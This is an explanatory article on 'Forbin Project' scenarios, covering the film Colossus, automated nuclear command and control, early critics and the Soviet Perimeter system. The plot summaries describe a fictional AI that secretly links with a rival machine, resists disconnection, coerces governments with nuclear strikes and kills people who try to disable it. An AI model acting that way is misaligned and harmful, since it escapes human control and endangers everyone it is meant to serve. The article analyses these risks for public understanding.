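# Forbin Project scenarios: automated nuclear command and the fear that rival machines could join against people

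## What is a Forbin Project scenario?

A Forbin Project scenario is a hypothetical catastrophe in which AI systems that control rival states' nuclear weapons make contact, cooperate, and use the weapons to coerce people. The name comes from *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 American film directed by Joseph Sargent and based on *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. In both versions, the United States entrusts its nuclear arsenal to a computer designed by the scientist Charles Forbin. The Soviet Union turns out to have done the same with a computer of its own, and the two machines join and take control of both countries.

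The disaster in the scenario happens because Colossus works better than its designers expected. Many fears about computers in nuclear command instead concern mistakes, such as a faulty sensor reporting an attack that is not happening and a real missile being launched in reply. The scenario involves two subjects that specialists usually study separately: the automation of nuclear forces, and whether AI systems with different owners could act together against those owners.

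### The story

Early in the film the President announces on television that a machine has been in charge of the country's defence since three o'clock that morning. *Overview — Colossus*, a page on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, reproduces the speech. Colossus studies the intelligence that reaches it, decides from that alone whether an attack is coming, and chooses and fires the weapons itself. The President praises it for having no fear, hate or temper, and assures viewers that it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat". SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* shows that the novel contains a nearly identical line and also gives an economic motive, which is that a country with such a computer can spend less on its army. Kelly Parks, in the fan review *Colossus*, finds a diplomatic motive in the film, where giving up control proves that the United States cannot start a nuclear war.

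The builders also made sure nobody could interfere with Colossus. It lies inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a belt of radiation around it. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's line "No human being can touch Colossus".

Soon after it starts up, Colossus reports that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built Guardian, a computer with the same job. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but didn't know what it was. Both machines ask to be linked to each other, and both governments agree. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, the governments first take precautions to protect their secrets.

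The exchange begins with the multiplication table. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* (2019), a detailed description of the film's computer, quotes Forbin as saying that it got from there to calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours the printout contains a new statement about gravitation. The machines then switch to a code of their own, which *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California platform, calls an "intersystem language," and the scientists on both sides can no longer follow. The President and his Soviet counterpart fear that the computers are trading secrets, and they agree to cut the line.

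Colossus searches for another route, finds none, and displays an ultimatum: "IF LINK NOT RESTORED ACTION WILL BE TAKEN". The leaders refuse. Colossus fires a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The Americans reconnect in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets reconnect too late, and the American missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. *Overview — Colossus* puts the death toll in the hundreds of thousands, while Parks describes a town of 6,000. The smaller figure fits better with the film's closing speech, in which the machine says it has killed thousands.

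Each computer has struck the enemy's country, as its builders meant it to, but both are using their missiles to make the same demand. The cooperation is plainer in the novel, where both machines refuse to intercept any missile until the link between them is restored. They then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands.

From this point people do the machines' work for them. Soviet agents kill Kuprin, Guardian's designer, because the computers threaten Moscow with a missile. Forbin's staff build Colossus a voice and install cameras and microphones so that it can watch him. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them. The computer has to order the two governments to aim them at countries outside its control.

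The governments see that the order gives technicians who handle the missiles a chance to swap the warheads' arming modules for dummies, as Jovial Jay recounts in *Colossus*, a review for the site RetroZap. Meanwhile, Forbin's programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Both plans fail. Colossus has the programmers shot and later blows up missile sites in both countries to punish the tampering. In a worldwide broadcast, it offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", and it tells Forbin that people will come to love it. "Never!" he answers. In the novel, the punishment falls on Los Angeles, and the last word is "Never?", with a question mark.

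Most of the evidence suggests that Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, become one machine in the film, although USC's essay has Colossus destroy Guardian once their data banks have merged. On that reading, the film would be about one computer's conquest of another, and their cooperation would be a ruse. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* records that the machine is called Colossus at the start, Unity after it merges with Guardian, and World Control in the broadcast. Jovial Jay has Colossus announce that the two are now one, and SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* has them rule at the end "as a single entity". The merged machine keeps the Colossus logo, which may explain the USC essay's mistake. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, writes that in the novel, too, the computers "link themselves into a supermachine".

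### The five steps

The plot breaks down into five claims about what people and machines might do:

1. People delegate launch authority to a machine.
2. The machine pursues its mandate in a way they did not intend.
3. It contacts the rival's machine and cooperates with it.
4. Both machines coerce people with the weapons.
5. Nobody can switch them off.

The numbers do not follow the order of events, since Forbin's team gives up the off switch before Colossus makes its first decision.

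The second step depends on a difference between two descriptions of Colossus. The President describes a machine that responds to attack, but in its broadcast Colossus says its purpose is to prevent war. That is a much larger job. It gives Colossus a reason to control everyone who could start a war, including its own government, even in peacetime, when a machine that only answered attacks would have nothing to do. The President's assurance that Colossus cannot act without a threat also leaves Colossus to decide what counts as a threat.

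*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* connects Colossus's behavior to instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that very different goals lead systems to the same intermediate aims, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Colossus improves its own reasoning and hardware, seizes weapons, and kills to secure obedience. Nobody gave it those aims, but they all help it prevent war.

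### From sensor to launch crew

Delegating launch authority to a computer can mean different things, depending on which part of the existing command system the computer takes over. That system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry a launch order to the forces.

The path begins with early warning, the satellites, radars and computers meant to detect a missile attack before it lands. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars track the missiles later in their flight. Because these systems can give false alarms, officers judge whether the signals are real before they alert the President.

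Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* describes what outsiders believe happens next in the United States, where the details remain classified. The Defense Department keeps a range of strike plans ready. The President consults the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, then decides alone. To order a strike, the President uses the "football", a case of communication equipment and a codebook, which a service member always keeps close by. The President also carries a "biscuit" with codes to prove who is giving the order. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, and the Secretary of Defense or another official generally confirms that it came from the President. Strategic Command passes it to crews on land and at sea, who verify it themselves and launch, and the whole procedure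 takes minutes.

These checks verify where the order came from and leave the President to decide whether it is wise. Military law gives people further down the chain of command little room to object. Disobeying a superior's lawful command in wartime can carry the death penalty, and Brookings notes that service members may generally infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". That exception is narrow, but a human officer can at least use it to refuse an order.

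Short missile flight times leave leaders little time to decide how to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Leaders who trust their sensors can launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. They would then be acting before an explosion could confirm that the attack was real.

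Leaders can instead wait and rely on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive a nuclear attack. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, that expected loss comes chiefly from a second strike. An attacker might try to prevent retaliation through decapitation, an attack meant to kill leaders or cut their communications before they can order a second strike, much as a burglar might cut the telephone line before breaking in.

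The danger of decapitation gives a state a reason to spread launch authority beyond one leader. Under predelegation, officers below the head of state receive advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Under automated retaliation, a system sends the order to strike back without a human decision at the time.

Colossus has wider powers than either arrangement requires. Dellinger describes the novel's computer as built to react automatically to nuclear aggression, but the film's President says Colossus will act once it decides that an attack is imminent. On those terms, it could fire before the enemy had launched any missiles, which even launch on warning does not allow.

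Military writers describe people's role in such decisions by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Under the definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop if the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this wording and contrasts it with two looser arrangements. In one, the system acts by itself, but a person on the loop supervises it and can stop it. In the other, people are out of the loop and have no part in the decision.

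A bank keeps the customer in the loop if it sends a payment only after the customer has chosen the recipient and confirmed the amount. A driver using cruise control is on the loop, because the car holds its speed by itself but the driver can brake. An airbag leaves the driver out of the loop because no driver could react fast enough. Like the airbag, Colossus leaves people out of the loop.

The American launch procedure puts the President in the loop. But the definition covers only the selection of targets and the authorization to fire, not what the person knows, so a President who orders a strike because a computer wrongly reported an attack is still in the loop.

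### One step without the others

A real system can show one of the five steps without the others. Past US presidents occasionally delegated launch authority to other people, according to Brookings. The nearest known case of delegation to a machine is Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system for ordering retaliation after an attack has destroyed the leadership. No one claims that it has goals of its own or a link to an American counterpart.

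Machines that follow their instructions in unwelcome ways are common and mostly harmless. A navigation program designed to minimize travel time may send lorries through a village whose streets are too narrow for them. Unlike the machines in a Forbin Project scenario, the program controls no weapons and has not joined with another machine.

Contact between computers is just as ordinary. USC's essay notes that the film was released a few months after computers at UCLA and Stanford first connected on ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. Today network equipment in Russia and the United States exchanges traffic all day. Cooperation is harder. David Pynadath, an AI researcher writing in USC ICT's humorous series *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), says that such machines would need to discover each other, communicate, and coordinate. He adds that Guardian has a decentralized design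 and Colossus a centralized one, so they must first find common ground in mathematics. In the story, people approve the contact but never the joint action that follows. An ordinary data link between two countries is not evidence of such joint action.

Governments have threatened each other with nuclear weapons for decades, so this kind of coercion does not require a computer. It does not require much intelligence either. USC ICT's essay reduces Colossus's whole method to one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* criticizes the film for giving little proof of the machine's genius beyond what Forbin says about it. That hardly matters for this part of the plot, because a much less intelligent machine could make the same threat if it had the missiles.

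Nobody can switch off a ballistic missile once it leaves its silo, because its crew cannot call it back. In the film, a whole command system has no off switch, and several critics consider this the film's weakest point. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds nearly everything else in the plot believable. SFFWorld calls the novel's reasons for the missing off switch "plausible, but not great", and USC finds a critique built on such a premise too implausible to have much effect.

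Jones gave Colossus no off switch because a Soviet agent could reach any switch that an American could, and one of Forbin's senior colleagues in the novel is a Soviet spy. Pynadath compares Colossus with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut can shut down. HAL came from a space programme, while Colossus came from a military defence programme whose backers worried more about enemy tampering than about the machine.

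The five steps are separable, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole scenario. The scenario requires all five, so it cannot be more likely than its least likely step. If, for illustration, each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent (0.5⁵).

The conditional probabilities need not be equal, though. A state that gives a machine launch authority because it fears a surprise attack will also want to protect that machine from sabotage, and those protections make it harder for the state itself to regain control. Delegation therefore makes it more likely that the state will be unable to shut the machine down, but it has no such obvious effect on whether the machine would cooperate with its rival.

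## Who first warned that computers might decide to launch?

One of the earliest warnings came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, six years before Jones published *Colossus*. *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, by Bynum, traces the beginnings of cybernetics, the science of feedback systems, to Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought it quite possible that learning machines would program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". He suspected that simpler machines that did not learn already had a part in it.

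### Winning by the wrong rules

Wiener's evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing machines gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces captured and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also went back over the games it had played and changed the weights to favour whatever had led to wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that a machine can produce more than its maker put into it, contrary to what people believed.

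A machine can learn checkers from a record of real games, but there is no such record for nuclear war. Wiener wrote that humanity would probably be extinct before a machine had seen enough real wars to learn from. The machine would therefore have to train on war games, as staff officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. For example, a game that gave points for destroying enemy missile silos and deducted none for losing cities would reward a strategy that destroyed the silos even if it lost every city.

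This can happen even when the machine works correctly. Wiener compared it to "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy.

The owner of the bottle factory has six months to notice the problem, but Wiener worried that with faster machines, people might not find out in time that they needed to intervene. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Jones made Colossus unstoppable by leaving out the off switch, but a fast enough machine that had one could be just as hard to stop, because people might not know when to use it.

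Wiener wanted the builders of any machine whose actions were fast and irrevocable to be sure that they had given it the purpose they really desired, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was extrapolating from board games, and he admitted that the machines still played the end of a checkers game clumsily. He had good evidence that a program could outplay its programmer within fixed rules, but he described no military system that had gone wrong in this way.

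### The computer professionals

By the early 1980s, many of those giving this warning worked with computers. False alarms at American warning centres in 1979 and 1980 had worried them, as had talk of launching on warning. In *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* (1981), Phillips argued that a launch-on-warning policy could only make an accidental war more likely. Schaefer, in *'Launch On Warning'*, compared a serious fault in the warning system to the failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions.

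The best-organized critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group that included university and industry researchers. One of them, the computer scientist Alan Borning, wrote the most thorough account of the problem. His *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) examined the computers that the two superpowers already had and those the Pentagon planned to build.

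Two of the plans dated from 1983. One came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme to build military systems that used artificial intelligence. It was to produce a robot vehicle for scouting and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would follow incoming reports, propose courses of action and send out orders.

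Borning believed that DARPA meant to tie these systems to nuclear war-fighting, and cited a requirement that some vehicles work in "high-radiation environments". That is weak evidence for the fear that a computer would decide to launch, because a vehicle can survive on a nuclear battlefield without controlling whether the war starts. He argued more convincingly that the battle-management system would probably give useful answers only in situations its experts had foreseen, and that a nuclear crisis was likely to produce others. CPSR published a critique of the initiative, and DARPA's director replied to it.

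The other plan, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, came closer to letting a machine decide to fire. The system, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It would first attack them while their engines were still burning, which meant acting within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. Borning concluded that national leaders would have virtually no chance to decide.

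The computer would be deciding to shoot at missiles, though, not cities. Borning accepted that switching on the shield by mistake would in itself be less serious than launching a missile by mistake. But some of the proposed weapons drew their power from nuclear explosions, and others would be launched from submarines and could look like an attack. He also expected the Pentagon to connect the shield to the rest of its strategic forces, so a false activation might trigger other responses.

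A Pentagon study team estimated that the shield would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. No one could test all of it under battle conditions without fighting a nuclear war. A second Pentagon panel, the Eastport Study Group, agreed that software was the project's main problem and recommended a looser design in which each battle station worked largely by itself. Borning answered that a station working alone would have to do everything the full system did. The stations would still affect each other, because one station's weapons would create noise in another's sensors.

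Computer scientists disagreed about missile defence. RISKS Forum (1985), an electronic digest about the dangers of computers, carried an exchange on the subject that included David Parnas, a leading critic of the software plans, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. Borning refers readers to Parnas for a critique of two proposed remedies, having computers write the programs and proving mathematically that the programs were correct. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* reproduces a petition by an assistant professor at Berkeley that called the project "technically dubious and politically unwise".

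Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the missile-defence programme, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system could go under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that this would be the worst possible time for an accident. Abrahamson's restriction would make the system safer than one that was always automatic, since it would remove the risk in peacetime and add none in a crisis. But it could not make the system safer than one that people always controlled, which was the comparison Borning cared about.

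### What a proof can prove

Brian Cantwell Smith, a CPSR member who worked at Xerox and Stanford, explained in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) why mathematical proof would not settle the matter. He began with an October night in 1960 when an American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. The example raises the question of whether a proof that the radar's program was correct would have prevented the mistake.

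Smith's answer was no. Such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, the written description of what it should do. The specification rests on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out, as the radar's model of the sky left out the moon. Similarly, some traffic lights detect waiting cars by their metal and may never change for a cyclist. Proving that the light's program matches its specification would not help the cyclist, because the underlying model of traffic contains no bicycles.

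At the time, researchers could prove the correctness of programs up to several hundred lines long, so they were far from being able to do so for the missile shield's software. Smith's argument would hold even if they could prove ten million lines correct. It applied to the intentions behind a program as well as to the facts it left out. He described a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and a technician writes a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing what the people wanted.

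Smith describes the same gap between instruction and purpose that Wiener did. Wiener had imagined a learning machine that found its own strategy and surprised its makers, but in Smith's account ordinary engineering produces the gap.

People can sometimes close that gap, as the officers did when they doubted the report from Greenland. But Smith pointed out that including people makes the system harder to verify, because nobody can prove much about what a person will do. Without people, designers can be more certain of what the machine will do, but they lose the chance to catch its mistakes. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* later raised similar worries and recommended keeping AI out of nuclear command, because engineers cannot assure its safety, and using as little software as possible.

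### The case for speed

Supporters wanted a faster response because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the other side's missile silos. If the United States launched on warning, the Soviet warheads would land on empty silos. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy could never be sure the United States would not use it. On this view, the ability to launch on warning helps deter an attack even if no president intends to use it.

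Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, worked out how a limited version might operate. He would have activated it only if the American submarine force became vulnerable. When infrared satellites detected a massive attack, about 50 missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command could arm them in flight. National leaders would only have to judge whether the attack was real, since planners would have settled everything else in advance.

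Garwin also calculated the danger of an accidental launch. He multiplied the number of stray signals the missiles might receive in a year by the chance that any one signal would match the launch code. He found that even at 1,000 signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought that Garwin had measured the wrong danger. Garwin had calculated the risk that a random signal would trigger a launch, but the more likely failure is that people send the correct code because they have received a false warning. His plan relied on a single kind of sensor where existing practice required two, and the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming without knowing that they were unarmed.

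Borning thought that the United States had come nowhere near launching in 1979 or 1980, because people had time to notice that the computers were wrong. He saw a greater risk in a combination of events, such as a computer failure during an international crisis when both sides had already raised their alert levels. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US Secretary of Defense, complained that the public discussion contained more alarm than advice on reducing the danger. He added that some uncertainty would remain however good the equipment and training became.

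### Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, with CPSR's support, to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. His complaint left out missile defence because he objected to retaliatory weapons but not to interceptors.

He argued that launching on warning would violate the Constitution in two ways. It would start a war without Congress, which alone has the power to declare one, and it would hand the President's power to wage war to a computer. In the transcript of the appeal hearing, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said that Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy. The second objection would remain even if Congress did so.

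The government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not try to defend launch on warning as a good idea. He said it was not for the court to settle whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens). He argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the President and Congress, and that Congress had been paying for whatever the military was developing. One judge objected that funding something is not the same as approving it. When Penrose said that a nuclear launch would at least be limited in time, a judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

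Penrose's better argument was about decapitation. He said a missile from a submarine near the coast might reach Washington in three minutes, and that a year later it might take only 90 seconds. Johnson's reading of the Constitution would forbid Congress and the President to prepare any response fast enough to deter such an attack. One of the judges agreed that the ability to respond could be a powerful deterrent.

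Johnson had already lost in the district court, where the judge held in 1984 that the case raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1985 on a different ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions, or rulings on questions that no actual dispute requires them to answer. This weakness had shown at the hearing, when a judge asked whether the capability existed. Brisson first called it "openly threatened and certainly possible", then said that it did exist and that Johnson might need to amend his complaint. Neither court ruled on whether the law allows a computer to make the launch decision.

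Forces might still launch on warning in a crisis, even if this was not official policy. Weinberger had told senators that the new MX missiles would be vulnerable in their silos "only if we ride out the attack", and then refused to say whether the United States was moving towards launching sooner. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified to Congress that stated doctrine was a poor guide and that American forces relied heavily on launch on warning. Soviet Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov denied in 1983 that his country was adopting the policy, while the Pentagon said that Soviet crews practised launching under time pressure.

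Even Blair's testimony supports only part of Johnson's case. Forces ready to launch on warning can still wait for a human order, so the policy does not by itself put a computer in charge. Johnson seems to have adjusted his argument in a later suit, which Borning describes as still under way in 1987. There he claimed that, because so little time would be available, the President's power would pass to subordinates, which would be predelegation to people rather than to a computer.

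### Did anyone expect the machines to cooperate?

Wiener came nearest to imagining a machine that ruled people. He took seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might gain control of mankind, and he compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, Wiener wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Colossus dominates Forbin in much the same way, but Wiener's machine has no foreign counterpart to join. When he warned of disaster if two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose, he meant a machine and the people who use it, not two machines like Colossus and Guardian.

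Among the critics of the 1980s, Borning wrote most directly about machines on both sides. He described the American and Soviet forces as a single system, in which an alert in one country might trigger one in the other and push both towards war. In his account, the two sides' computers are dangerous together because each side is preparing to fight the other, even though the computers never exchange messages or share an aim.

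None of these critics described rival computers uniting against their owners, and some wanted better communication between the United States and the Soviet Union. Phillips wrote that highly reliable communication links between the two countries would make dependence on computer warnings less dangerous. Borning worried that the hot line between Washington and Moscow ended in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, neither of which could withstand a nuclear attack, and he discussed proposals to add more routes. These links were for people, and would have let a leader ask the other side whether an attack was real before acting on a computer's report.

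## Has any state built a machine that can retaliate on its own?

There is no good evidence that any state has put into service a machine that can retaliate on its own, though Soviet engineers designed one. In 1985, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automatic system better known as the Dead Hand. If Soviet leaders switched it on in a crisis and then died in an attack, a few officers in a bunker could launch the country's surviving missiles. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so Americans who worried about computers and launch orders at the time never discussed it.

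Accounts of Perimeter contradict each other, partly because "automatic" can describe different stages of the response to an attack. Sensors and computers can confirm that an attack has happened, decide to retaliate, or transmit the order to the missiles. A machine retaliates on its own only if it makes the decision.

### What the United States automated

The United States automated air defence first. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the Air Force began operating in 1958, fed radar reports from across North America into large computers, which tracked aircraft, displayed them to operators and calculated courses for interceptors. The computers could also steer BOMARC, an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Operators still decided which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to send. Like Reagan's later missile shield, SAGE was meant to stop an attack,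 and it had no role in retaliation.

The United States relied on people for retaliation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from the President. This policy, called predelegation, guarded against decapitation without using a computer, but it also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

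A commander with authority also needs a way to reach the forces. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, used rockets that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Commanders would record an order and launch a rocket, which would broadcast the recording over a wide area from high above the Earth. The crews who heard the order would still have to check it and launch their own weapons.

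Soviet officers saw such systems as a sign that the United States was preparing to attack. One of them was Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that operates the country's land-based missiles. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of a Pentagon contractor's interviews with Soviet and American planners, Korobushin recalled American flying command centres that used a recording of the President's voice to activate launch commands. He said the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system" in 1977.

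### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union was more vulnerable to a strike on its leaders because very few people could authorize a launch. Soviet leaders had feared since Brezhnev's time that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to the journalist David Hoffman in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. The fear grew when the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe in the 1980s. Vitaly Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw military industry, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and so could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow.

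Soviet strategy made the problem worse. Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that a high-level commission in the late 1960s recommended that the country absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. Hardened silos could protect the missiles, but the missiles would be useless if nobody survived to order their launch.

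The procedure begins while the leaders are still alive. In peacetime the command system physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, a duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call that probably includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They can use their terminals, the Russian equivalent of the American nuclear football, to send a "preliminary command". This connects the links through which a launch order would travel but doesn't launch anything, so the leaders can send it on weaker evidence than they would want before firing a missile.

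The preliminary command also authorizes at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, and if sensors have detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, mentions detectors for seismic signals and other effects of an explosion. Neither a broken cable that cut off Moscow nor an earthquake that shook the seismic detectors would meet both conditions by itself.

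Hoffman describes the same arrangement as a checklist in an interview that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced. Three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground near a small town outside Moscow. They check whether the leaders have turned the switch on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and whether there is evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers are yes, the officers have the power to launch.

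The biggest gap in what outsiders know about the system is how freely those officers could decide, and Podvig writes that the degree of their autonomy is unknown. They might have orders to launch as soon as the conditions are met, in which case they would do little more than pass on the equipment's result. Or they might have permission to launch and be free to wait or refuse. Both cases meet the definition of a human in the loop, because a person authorizes the launch in each.

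If the officers decide to retaliate, they launch the command rockets. Korobushin said the rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary Soviet missile silos could. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes. The order goes directly to individual silos, whose missiles can launch even if all other communications have failed and the local crews do nothing. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the order too, directly or through relay stations, but the chapter mentions automatic launch only for missiles in silos.

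The Soviet Union tested the command rockets on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (P. D. Smith, 2009) describes how a missile left Kapustin Yar, a test site east of what is now Volgograd, and an intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later. Western satellites observed the launch, but nobody thought it remarkable. The test showed that an order from a command rocket could launch a distant missile, but it could not show how the officers in the bunker would make their decision.

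Perimeter is therefore more automatic than the American rocket system at the final step, when the missiles are launched. An American crew that received an order by rocket could still refuse it, but a Soviet missile crew may have no such chance once a Perimeter rocket is in the air. The officers in the bunker are probably the last people who could stop the launch.

### The version that would have launched itself

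Soviet designers considered leaving those officers out. The 2001 chapter describes an early plan in which the leaders would activate Perimeter after the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. If the leaders had failed to send that order after a false alarm, the system could have started a nuclear war.

The timer was attractive because leaders could start it after a doubtful warning and cancel it if the warning proved false. But the planners realized they might be unable to stop the countdown. According to the chapter, they took this danger into account when deciding how to deploy the system, and "by all indications" they never deployed it with automatic launch.

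Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a leading Soviet missile research institute, told Hines in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed another system. It would use seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry approved the idea. In the account Hines and colleagues recorded, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

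Discussion continued after the rejection. In a Central Committee document from 1985, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the department responsible for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. Podvig (2006) published an extract in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* and pointed out a detail that recalls Stanley Kubrick's film about a secret doomsday machine: Belyakov wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary, to discourage a decapitating attack.

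### The witnesses

Several Soviet officials nevertheless said that the automatic version existed. Korobushin, the most definite of them, told Hines in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, Korobushin answered that it was not switched on and that the leadership would activate it only during a crisis. This leaves open whether an earthquake could trigger it during a crisis.

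Korobushin was well placed to know, but his account is hard to reconcile with Surikov's. According to Surikov, Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject the trigger that Korobushin later said was in place. Korobushin also had a reason to exaggerate. He brought up the system while arguing that an American plan to strike Soviet leaders would have been futile, and the plan looks most futile if retaliation needs no survivors.

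Kataev sat in on that interview and gave Hines a longer account in June 1993. He said the central command could launch the command rockets directly, or a leader could release a lock and hand control to automatic sensors at each rocket. He also said the rockets were operational by the early 1980s. Kataev had spent years in the party department that helped decide which weapons to build, so he knew about projects and designs, but he had not operated the system.

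General Andrian Danilevich, who had shaped nuclear strategy at the General Staff, contradicted both men. He told Hines that the Soviet Union had considered such automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, presented these statements together and left open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational.

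The interviews were also imperfect evidence. Hines and his colleagues tried to question officials separately, because people interviewed together might intimidate one another or start to agree, but they did not always succeed. Many officials disliked tape recorders, and the records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews come from notes. Small differences in wording, such as whether a system "would" or "could" launch by itself, may therefore not reflect exactly what the witness said.

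Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the rocket forces, had the best view of Perimeter, the system that actually went into service. He was assigned to fix its problems in 1984. A year earlier, he had spent ten days in a flooded tunnel in the Ural Mountains, proving that a radio signal from a planned command post could get out through the rock. In a tribute to him in West Hawaii Today, Hoffman describes the system as partially automatic and says Yarynich had visited its spherical bunkers, where a few officers might one day have to decide whether to retaliate.

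Yarynich gave Bruce Blair details of Perimeter in the early 1990s. Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and later worked at the Pentagon, but he was studying the Soviet system from outside. When he made Perimeter public in the New York Times in 1993, The Independent reported that Russia might have inherited a "Doomsday machine". Other specialists the New York Times consulted thought Blair's theory unlikely but not impossible.

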